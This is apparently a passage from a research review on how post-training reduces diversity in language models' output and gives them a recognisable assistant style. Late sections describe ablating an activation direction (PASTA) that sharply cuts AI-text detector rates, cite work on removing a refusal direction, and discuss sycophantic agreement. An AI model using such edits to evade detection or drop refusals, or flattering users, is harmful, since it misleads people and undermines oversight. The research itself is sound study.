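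Other experiments differ on which stage matters most. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) had two earlier OLMo models write stories and found that diversity fell most at DPO. Zhang and colleagues found a larger drop at SFT for poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3. The diversity score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, used a simpler test. They asked models to choose at random with given probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and compared 200 answers with the target. They measured the total variation distance, the share of the answers that would have to change to match the target. For OLMo 2, this distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR.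 For Mistral 7B, whose developers describe SFT but no RLHF, it rose from 0.20 to 0.45. By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5 given further pretraining on trillions of tokens, mostly code, did slightly better than its base model.

These experiments suggest that SFT and DPO both narrow a model's output, and that how much each contributes depends on the data and the task. So neither preference optimisation nor typicality bias among raters can be the whole explanation. RLVR usually adds little narrowing, as in Li and colleagues' comparison of stories.

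### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that users gain little variety by switching between models, because different models give similar answers. They chose 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They computed the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. The averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

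But 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what varied answers would score. The only reference figure in *Artificial Hivemind* comes from answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. Among many of the same answers, they compared pairs that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them were above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, about 61% of same-request pairs were above 0.8 under a sampling method intended to increase variety. Some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison implied.

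In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of the original answers, rivers appeared in 90% of them and weaving in 3%. One idea dominated, with a long tail of rare ones. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how many would do so if asked today, so although the answers still look like collapse, they may not be less varied than people's. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online survey to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the replies.

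Without a human comparison, we can't tell from the data how much variety post-training removed. Comparing the models with their base models would also help, because models with similar pretraining data might well converge on rivers before any post-training.

High similarity between models is compatible with the result from Sun and colleagues' classifier, which identified the right assistant for 97% of answers, because models can say similar things in distinguishable styles. Two models can both compare time to a river and still differ in how often they use "the", how they format lists and how they end their answers. Together, the two findings may be the clearest evidence that a recognisable style is separate from lost diversity.

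The separation isn't perfect, since an embedding of meaning may also reflect style. If all assistants share a register, their answers could score as more similar even when the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues checked for an effect of style by comparing answers to different requests. Similarity was almost the same within a model (0.111) as between models (0.109), so a model's own style evidently adds almost nothing when the topics differ. It remains unclear whether a style common to all models increases similarity when the topic is the same.

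### What a different prompt recovers

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how a finished model is used at inference time can't fix the loss of diversity on its own. Their main evidence is an experiment in which they began each of the Think models' replies with an empty reasoning section, so that the model had to answer straight away. Accuracy fell by 18 to 32% on most of the mathematics and code tasks, but diversity hardly changed on any task. This shows that writing out the reasoning isn't what makes the answers alike, but it doesn't show that every other change to the prompt would also fail.

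Zhang and colleagues' method, verbalized sampling, is one such change. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, and when the prompt requests a range of answers, the most typical reply contains a range. For poems, stories and jokes, this method scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as an ordinary request on an embedding-based measure of diversity.

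In one of their examples, the prompt was to begin a story with "Without a goodbye". Asked directly, the model wrote three stories in which Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

Human raters also noticed the increase. They compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

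| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list, and the probabilities added little. A model that writes five jokes in one reply has the earlier ones in its context and can avoid repeating them. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the same on simple questions with many right answers, where verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers in one list. The probabilities seem to matter more for poems and stories.

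The Tulu 3 result is the most relevant to Karouzos and colleagues' claim. With ordinary requests, the finished model's poems had less than a quarter of the base model's diversity. With verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues measured a diversity score of around 30% after every stage of post-training, about two thirds of the base model's 45.4%. So the model could still produce most of the variety that DPO seemed to remove when it was prompted this way. Verbalized sampling did not recover the remaining third or so of the base model's variety, which had already been lost by the end of SFT.

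Jang and colleagues' experiments help explain how both findings can be right. When they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52%. Across eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time, some with worked examples or step-by-step instructions, the distance from the target distribution never fell below 0.43. It fell to 0.03 with two prompts that asked for the whole distribution in one reply.

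That last figure is weak evidence, because the request had stated the target probabilities and the model could repeat them. A harder test used 100 questions from American opinion surveys, where the model had to know how the public had answered. Having GPT-4o play 100 people with different backgrounds and counting their answers gave a distance of 0.46 from the real results, while asking it directly for the percentages gave 0.22. The model had therefore kept some of its knowledge of how people differ, although its individual answers didn't reflect it.

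Karouzos and colleagues drew their answers one at a time, and Jang and colleagues found that prompts fail in that setting. The claim by Karouzos and colleagues holds for answers drawn this way, but it is too strong as a general statement. The obvious experiment is to use verbalized sampling on the Olmo 3 models and score the answers on the same 15 tasks.

Other methods at inference time raise measured diversity. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that tuned models usually wrote more varied stories when the prompt was plain text instead of a chat template. They also let the base model guide the tuned model's choice of each token, which typically increased variety without lowering quality. This method requires access to both models. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in different languages increases diversity.

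However, measured diversity can increase without more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors with more elaborate prompts, such as one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that a labelling model could classify, and the number of dimensions along which the embeddings varied nearly tripled. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Much of the increase in measured diversity may have been new wording for old ideas.

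There is much less evidence that these prompts remove the assistant style. Zhang and colleagues also had models play people who were being urged to give to charity. With verbalized sampling, the replies were nearly as varied as real people's but still harder to read. The story about the last star has a new subject but still uses a very familiar kind of sentence: "It wasn't a violent explosion, no supernova spectacle, just a gentle fade". These examples suggest that a prompt can reverse post-training's effect on variety while leaving its effect on style nearly unchanged. Comparing stories written with and without verbalized sampling, using a detector or a count of Biber's features, would show how general this is.

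### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping

Some of the variety in a base model's output is nonsense, so a model that stops making mistakes will produce less varied answers. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore counted only variety among acceptable outputs. They gave 108 loosely specified programming tasks to Llama models at different stages of training. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors on every test input, and two programs counted as different if they gave different results on at least one. They also tested the models on 100 story prompts, using another model to judge quality and similarity.

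Models often had less diverse outputs after preference optimisation by the usual measures, but more diverse outputs when only acceptable ones were counted. Suppose that 20 of a base model's 100 programs run, and 18 of those do different things. If 80 of the tuned model's 100 programs run and 40 of those do different things, the tuned model has less variety per working program, but it produces so many more working programs that the user gets more than twice as many different ones. These numbers are invented, but Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern in code.

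Whether this makes up for the narrowing depends on how the model is used. The tuned model is better for someone who wants 40 different programs. Most users take one answer per request, so they benefit from its reliability and never see the other answers. The loss becomes visible when many people ask for the same thing.

Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss was real narrowing by comparing the variety among all answers with the variety among correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% in one set of programming problems and less than 10% in another. So the objection that the lost variety was just wrong answers largely holds for these programming problems, but not for following instructions.

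The narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. On school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement, but its 16 answers were also so alike that they were hardly independent votes. Among models with similar accuracy on harder problems, those with more varied correct answers gained more from voting.

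For creative writing, no checker can separate errors from unusual choices. A judging model preferred stories from Think and Instruct over the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the tuned models' stories were 63% less varied. Some of the base model's variety was surely incoherence, and some was probably good ideas that the tuned models no longer produce by default.

Peeperkorn and colleagues' experiment is more informative here because it includes human stories. They collected 50 human responses to each of 53 prompts and had the models continue each response from its first 20 tokens. They embedded all the stories and measured how many of the models' stories fell within the region that human stories occupy, and how much of that region the models' stories covered. After tuning, more of the models' stories fell inside the region, but they covered less of it. Post-training therefore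 brought the content of these models' stories closer to that of human stories while making it less varied. Reinhart and colleagues, however, found that the grammar of tuned models had moved away from that of human writing.

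## How much information does post-training add?

Post-training seems to add little information compared with pretraining, at least for the tasks researchers have measured. On school mathematics, a program the size of a small photograph brings a large base model close to the best score its testers could get from it. These experiments didn't measure style, but other evidence suggests that a model can learn an assistant's outward manner from very few examples. A small change can still affect nearly everything a model writes, because each word influences the words that follow.

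### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model has been trained on quizzes, forum arguments and advice columns, and could continue a question in the style of any of them. On this view, post-training mainly teaches it to use the style of an advice column.

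If that is right, a few examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit and wrote most of the rest themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but the researchers kept the answers close to one style, for instance by dropping Stack Exchange answers written in the first person. People who compared answers to 300 new prompts rated the model's as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google Bard's 58% of the time, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time.

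Such comparisons reward style as well as substance, so the preferred model can be much less accurate. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the same 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On a test of school mathematics, the first copy solved 14.7% of the problems and the second 46.5%. When GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair, it picked the first copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%. The preference results for *LIMA* are therefore good evidence that 1,000 examples can teach a model to sound like an assistant, but much weaker evidence about its abilities.

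### Ranking each word in the base model's predictions

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested the hypothesis more directly, by comparing a base model with its tuned version one token at a time. Suppose someone asks which animal is the largest, and the tuned model answers, "Great question! The largest animal is the blue whale." At each position, the researchers give the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far. They then look up how highly the base model ranks the token that the tuned model wrote next. If we treat each word as one token, the ranks might look like this:

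| Tuned model's token | Great | question | ! | The | largest | animal | is | the | blue | whale | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's rank | 60 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A position counts as unshifted if the base model ranks the token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. In this invented answer, only "Great" is shifted. The base model would hardly ever start an answer that way, but after "Great" it readily predicts "question", and it learned the facts about blue whales in pretraining.

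Lin and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 prompts with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The shifted tokens were mostly words like "Thank", "However" and "Remember", along with words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Tokens that stated facts mostly did not shift. For example, when the tuned model named the Chihuahua in one answer, the base model also ranked that word first.

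The shifts were also largest near the start of an answer, partly because the method gives the base model more of the tuned model's answer to work from at each step. The test therefore measures how well a base model can continue an answer that a tuned model has begun. Given only the question about animals, the base model might write another quiz question instead of an answer.

Comparing ranks also misses changes in probability that leave the order the same. In the earlier example of three jokes, training raised the most common joke from 50% to 78% without changing the order, so the test would find no shift even though the model had lost much of its variety. The test would also miss a model using "the" somewhat less often than its base version, as long as "the" kept its rank wherever it appeared. Yet small differences in the frequency of common words are a large part of what still identifies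 a model after editing. The test is good at detecting openings and stock phrases, which human editors also notice first, but it often misses the other features that identify a model.

Lin and colleagues next tried to produce an assistant without any further training. They gave base models a short system prompt and three example answers, each welcoming the question, listing points in detail and ending with a summary and disclaimers. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their tuned versions on ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and depth. These ratings are open to the same objection as those for *LIMA*, but they show that three examples can convey much of an assistant's manner.

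### Supervised fine-tuning shifts more words than reinforcement learning

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used the rank test to compare training with SFT and with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on the same sort of reasoning problems. They trained two Qwen3 models and a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1 once with each method.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
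|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The words that shifted after SFT included "requested" and "allowed", which belong to the phrasing of the exercises. After GRPO, they were more often words like "count" and "sum". Although GRPO caused the smaller shift, it raised Qwen3-8B's score on the study's own reasoning test from 41% to 52%, while SFT raised it only to 45%. A plausible reason is that SFT trains a model to copy someone else's answers, including their phrasing, whereas reinforcement learning rewards answers the model produced itself.

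These models had already been through post-training, so the figures describe an additional round of it. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, found the same contrast starting from a true base model, Qwen2.5 32B. They also used a better measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of the candidate tokens and not just the rank of one. It averages the two models' distributions and measures how far each lies from the average:

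$$JS(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q).$$

The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with one RLVR method, and at more than 98% with a more conservative one. SFT changed far more positions. In OLMo's stories, too, RLVR added little to the style that SFT and DPO had produced.

*Rebellious Student* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning method that changes many more positions than GRPO does and often promotes words that were unlikely under the base model. The paper used the same divergence test, so the difference comes from the training method, not the measurement.

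### The shortest program that reaches a score

The number of shifted tokens doesn't measure how much information post-training adds. Memorising a telephone directory takes far more information than learning to write in capitals, yet it would shift almost no tokens, while writing in capitals would shift almost all of them.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure information more directly. They define a task $T$ as a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at a score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

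$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta \,\}.$$

If the program can also use a model with weights $\theta$, the definition becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}.$$

Suppose the task is to solve 90% of a set of school mathematics problems. Without a model, the program must contain everything needed to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it is presumably very long. With a model, it may need little more than a good prompt. The difference between the two lengths is how much information the model holds about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks require a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

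Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the shortest that reached each score. Some contained a prompt with examples, others training data and code to fine-tune the model, and others extra weights to add to it. They counted the Python script but not the standard libraries it calls. They also used the model itself to compress prompts and training data, so a token to which the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,000 takes about ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to a program's length.

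Without such help, the three base models tested solved between 3% and 30% of the mathematics problems. A 545-byte program, much of it the script, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and the longest programs did little better. For comparison, the first stage of pretraining for the 7-billion-parameter version used about 24 terabytes of text. A program of about 500 bytes raised that smaller model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. On a test of following precise instructions, such as "do not use commas", all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 1.25 megabytes.

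Post-training greatly shortened the programs. The table shows the length at which two base models stopped improving.

| Base model | Task | Length of program |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Mathematics | 625 KB |
| Olmo 3 7B | Following instructions | about 3 MB |
| SmolLM3 3B | Mathematics | about 6 GB |

After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference. The lengths in the table are 500 to 5 million times that. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's best score on mathematics, for example, rose from 58.4% to 82.8%.

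The information that the programs no longer had to supply was now in the weights. One way to match a tuned model's score is to rebuild its weights from those of the base model and then run the short program that works with them. If $K$ is the length of the shortest description of the tuned weights for someone who already has the base weights, then

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{base}) \leq K(\theta_{tuned} \mid \theta_{base}) + C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{tuned}) + \text{constant}.$$

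So post-training added at least as much information as the reduction in a task's complexity, apart from the small constant. But the measured lengths are only upper bounds. SmolLM3's 6 gigabytes are about the size of its complete weights, so the program probably stored an entire retrained model, and a much shorter program may exist.

An upper limit on the amount is easier to estimate. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2024), who compressed the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base to about one bit per weight with little loss of performance. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is just under a gigabyte. This figure is probably still much too high, because the training examples for a single task take up only a few megabytes.

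The comparison may overstate the effect of general post-training for two reasons. First, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, the developers included training data for both tests in post-training, so the models were trained specifically for them. Second, the base checkpoints generally came from before a late phase of pretraining, which for Olmo 3 included instruction data, and that phase may account for some of the difference.

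None of these tasks tests style, although the definition could cover one that does. The inputs could be openings of human texts, and the score could be a detector's verdict or the distance from human writing on Biber's features. Researchers would need to measure the length of the shortest program that makes a base model write like its tuned version, and of the shortest program that makes the tuned version write like a person. The results from *LIMA* and from Lin and colleagues' three examples suggest that the first program is short.

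The second could be short too. Style prompts mostly fail, but that isn't evidence about other kinds of program. Anand and colleagues removed a single direction from a model's activations, and storing such a direction would take about 8 kilobytes for a model with 4,096 activations per layer. Fine-tuning on an author's books takes more data, but it also teaches the model much more than how to avoid its default style.

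### Does post-training change more than format?

Raghavendra and colleagues object that many abilities keep improving as post-training continues. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, with at least 10,000 examples in the largest training sets. The score $P$ rose roughly as a power of the number of examples $D$, so that $P \propto D^{1/b}$. If $b = 5$, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. The curve must eventually flatten because scores cannot exceed 100%, but it had not flattened after the first thousand examples.

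To see what the models were learning, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Format errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500 mathematics problems. This supports the hypothesis as a claim about format but counts against it as a claim about abilities. However, "format" here meant splitting a problem into smaller questions and marking off the final answer, which is much simpler than an assistant's whole style. Splitting up a problem is also partly a skill, because it can make the answer more accurate.

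Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that doing a task very well can take a much longer program than doing it fairly well, which is why their definition includes the score. In their own results, going from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long. The two groups largely agree about the facts but disagree about whether a model that needs thousands of examples to reach its best score had already learned the ability "almost entirely" in pretraining. The hypothesis as first stated is too vague to settle that.

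Another objection comes from psychology. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants, who gave nearly 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed a key to show whether a word such as "seaplane" exists. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the response the person made. Tuned models predicted people's responses less well than their base models in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models.

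These are small differences by the usual standards, but for instruction-tuned Qwen models the gap grew with each generation:

| Generation | Average gap between base and tuned |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models were improving over the same period, so this doesn't show that the tuned models became worse in absolute terms. They may only have improved more slowly.

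Binz and colleagues conclude that overconfidence can't be the only reason tuned models predict people less well. A model that gives 95% to the correct answer of a puzzle is penalized heavily whenever a person gets the puzzle wrong. But extra confidence alone wouldn't change which response the model ranks as most likely, so its top prediction would match the person's choice as often as before. They found that it matched less often. The largest gaps were in reasoning and in experiments on language. A plausible explanation is that post-training rewards correct answers, while people rely on shortcuts and make predictable mistakes.

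This is good evidence that post-training changes more than the wording of answers, because the transcripts fix the format and leave only the choice open. But it isn't evidence that the change takes much information, since a slight general tendency towards correct answers could make a model a worse predictor in hundreds of experiments. Post-training can also have the opposite effect. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier collection of such experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on tasks new to it.

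*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) helps reconcile the two sides by separating what a model represents from how it uses it. Laubrock asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers could predict the right answer quite well from the models' internal activations, but the models' own answers didn't reflect it, and post-training made those answers slightly worse on average. Several base models were also poor at judging whether statements containing "not" were true, even though their activations distinguished true from false almost perfectly. In that case, post-training largely corrected their answers.

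Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a set of fine-tuning data. This improved the model's judgments of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its judgments of chat messages, so that it tended to mistake human messages for AI ones and vice versa. Knowledge from pretraining had survived, as the hypothesis predicts. But a modest amount of training determined whether the model's answers agreed with that knowledge or contradicted it, which is hardly just a change of format.

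Flattery may work similarly. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) located the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make it repeat a user's stated opinion, and found the same mechanism in the base model. Post-training had strengthened it while barely changing how the model retrieves the correct answer. Strengthening an existing mechanism may take little information, but a model that agrees too readily can mislead people on any subject.

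### How a few words redirect an answer

Meng and colleagues tested whether the few positions changed by reinforcement learning matter. They had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Wherever its predictions differed strongly from the trained model's, the trained model chose the next token, then the base model continued. They also ran the experiment in reverse, with the base model choosing a few tokens in the trained model's solutions. The table shows the results for two methods of reinforcement learning.

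| Method | Who wrote most of the text | Tokens replaced | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 3.9% | 8% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained model | 5.0% | 26% | about 8% |
| DAPO | Base model | 7.8% | 8% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained model | 10.1% | 45% | about 8% |

Replacing a few per cent of the tokens was enough to add or remove the whole benefit of training. Most of the base model's replacements were reasonable words, and a reader might not have noticed the difference. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements rose, so no single word was decisive.

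The experiment shows that the changes are sparse within each answer. That doesn't mean the training contained only a few dozen tokens' worth of information, because the trained model was needed throughout to determine where to make each change and what to write, and these differed for every problem. Task complexity addresses the separate question of how much information it takes to produce the changes.

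A property of the KL divergence shows why sparse changes can have such wide effects. If $P$ and $Q$ are two models' distributions over whole answers, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are their distributions over the next token at position $t$, then

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t E_{x_{<t} \sim P}\left[ D_{KL}\big(p_t(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, q_t(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big) \right].$$

The total difference is a sum over positions, and a single position can supply all of it. Suppose a tuned model begins its reply to a risky request with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, the base model does the reverse, and the two models continue identically after either word. The first term is then about 4.5 nats (6.5 bits) and every other term is zero, yet the tuned model refuses 99 requests in 100 and the base model refuses one. In a 200-word refusal, Lin and colleagues' test would count one marginal position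 and no shifted ones, because the base model ranks "Sorry" second.

Lin and colleagues classify "sorry" and "cannot" as stylistic tokens, along with "Thank". That describes the words reasonably well, but a refusal has very different consequences from a polite opening. So finding that few tokens shifted, or that most of the shifted tokens are connecting words, can't show that a model's behaviour has hardly changed.

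It isn't clear how much of the assistant style depends on such turning points. An opening like "Great question!" may lead even a base model to write a cheerful, well-organised answer. The participial clauses and nominalisations could follow from a few early choices, or from a slight preference at every place where they would fit. Repeating Meng and colleagues' experiment with stories would help distinguish these possibilities. The base model would write, the tuned model would choose the next word only where their predictions differed strongly, and the researchers would count Biber's features in the result. If replacing 5% of the words reproduced the tuned model's grammar, the style would depend mainly on a few choices. If it didn't, the style would consist mostly of small preferences spread through the text, as the evidence from word counts suggests. Even then, the change to the model could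 be small, because one simple rule can affect every word.

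## Where in the network does the style sit?

In several tuned models, much of the style that detectors recognise depends on a single direction in the model's activations. Removing that direction makes the text plainer and sometimes clumsier, but the same edit does almost nothing in two other models. Lost diversity is easier to tie to particular layers, mostly in the middle of the network. Both kinds of experiment show where an edit can undo part of what post-training did, but post-training may have made its changes elsewhere.

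### Activations and the residual stream

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer uses the current list and the lists for earlier tokens to compute an update, then adds it to the current list, number by number. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes it as the main channel through which layers pass information to each other. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

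An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions track a property of the text. For example, activations for French text might lie further along one direction than activations for English text. That alone doesn't show that the model uses the direction, so researchers change the activations along it and check whether the output changes. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing one direction largely stopped chat models from refusing requests.

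### Subtracting the base model from the tuned model

Anand and colleagues looked for a direction that separates a tuned model from its base version. They had both models continue 25 openings, five from each of their five kinds of text, and recorded the activations for every token the models wrote. At each layer $\ell$, they subtracted the base model's average activation from the tuned model's and scaled the result to length 1:

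$$v^\ell = \frac{\mu^\ell_{tuned} - \mu^\ell_{base}}{\lVert \mu^\ell_{tuned} - \mu^\ell_{base} \rVert}.$$

They then let the tuned model write while removing the part of every activation $x$ that lies along one of these directions:

$$x \leftarrow x - (x \cdot v)\,v.$$

They call the method PASTA, for "Post-training Alignment Signature Targeted Ablation".

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the base model's average is (1, 2) and the tuned model's is (4, 6), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (5, 5) lies 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 units along $v$. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which lies 0 units along $v$, so later layers get no information from that direction. In a real model, the thousands of directions at right angles to $v$ keep their values.

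In the example, activations average 2.2 units along $v$ in the base model and 7.2 in the tuned model. The edit sets every activation's component along $v$ to 0, so it doesn't restore the base model's values. Shifting the tuned model's activations back by 5 units would be a closer test of what post-training added.

Each layer yields its own direction. Anand and colleagues tried each one on the 25 openings and kept the one that led Pangram to flag the least text. They then removed that direction at every layer, so the experiment links the style to a direction but not to a particular layer. The direction may also capture more than style, because the two models' prompts differed and each model processed its own continuation. Running both models on the same text would remove the difference in content.

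### What the edit does to the writing

Anand and colleagues present PASTA as a way to study how models represent style, not as a way to avoid detection. Detection rates here are only a rough measure of how much of the style remains. The table gives the results for 500 new openings. Binoculars and ImBD are two other detectors that were not used to choose the direction.

| Tuned model | Flagged by Pangram before | Change, Pangram (points) | Change, Binoculars | Change, ImBD |
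|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 100.0% | −98.0 | −20.8 | −45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.2% | −95.6 | −58.8 | −47.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.8% | −94.8 | −32.6 | −35.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.0% | −89.7 | −10.8 | −87.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.6% | −87.2 | −26.0 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.4% | −74.9 | −47.0 | −40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8% | −73.2 | −26.4 | −24.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 99.0% | −36.4 | −42.9 | −7.0 |
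| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99.2% | −9.8 | −3.8 | −29.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 99.0% | −6.0 | +8.5 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.6% | −5.8 | +12.2 | −2.4 |

Pangram's rate fell by 73 to 98 points in seven of the eleven models. (The paper's text gives eight, but its table shows seven.) The other detectors' rates fell by much less. In a smaller test with 125 openings, Pangram flagged 30% of Llama's edited text and ImBD flagged 81%. The editing removed most of what Pangram detects but left much of what ImBD detects.

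As a control, Anand and colleagues removed random directions from four of the models. The best of five random directions lowered Pangram's rate by at most 1.6 points, compared with 70 to 99 for the chosen direction. This shows that removing just any direction isn't enough, but it's an easy test to pass. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it hardly disturbs the model. A harder control would remove a direction that accounts for as much of the activation as $v$ does but is unrelated to style, such as one that separates two topics.

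Detection fell a great deal even when the edit removed only a quarter of the component along the direction at a time. Because the edit acts on the residual stream at every layer, the reductions compound. After ten layers, only about 6% ($0.75^{10}$) of anything written along the direction earlier would remain.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the quality of 50 sets of continuations on a scale from 1 to 5. Edited text scored 0.76 lower than the tuned model's ordinary text for fluency and 0.74 lower for relevance to the prompt, while base models' text scored 1.69 and 2.82 lower. The edit removed a little under half of the tuned models' advantage over base models in fluency and about a quarter of their advantage in relevance. It barely affected detection in two of the five models tested, Tulu and OLMo, so the average may understate the damage to the other three. One of the researchers also rated 60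 pairs without knowing which was which and reached similar conclusions.

The examples show both the change in style and the damage. Qwen2.5 7B described a storm "rolling in like an endless ocean of dark clouds", a participial clause of the kind tuned models overuse. With the direction removed, it wrote, "The rain came down so hard as we walked through it." An essay by Llama went from competent academic prose to phrases like "the way we get these things, that's change". The bad writing may account for some of the drop in Pangram's rate.

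### Why Tulu and OLMo resist

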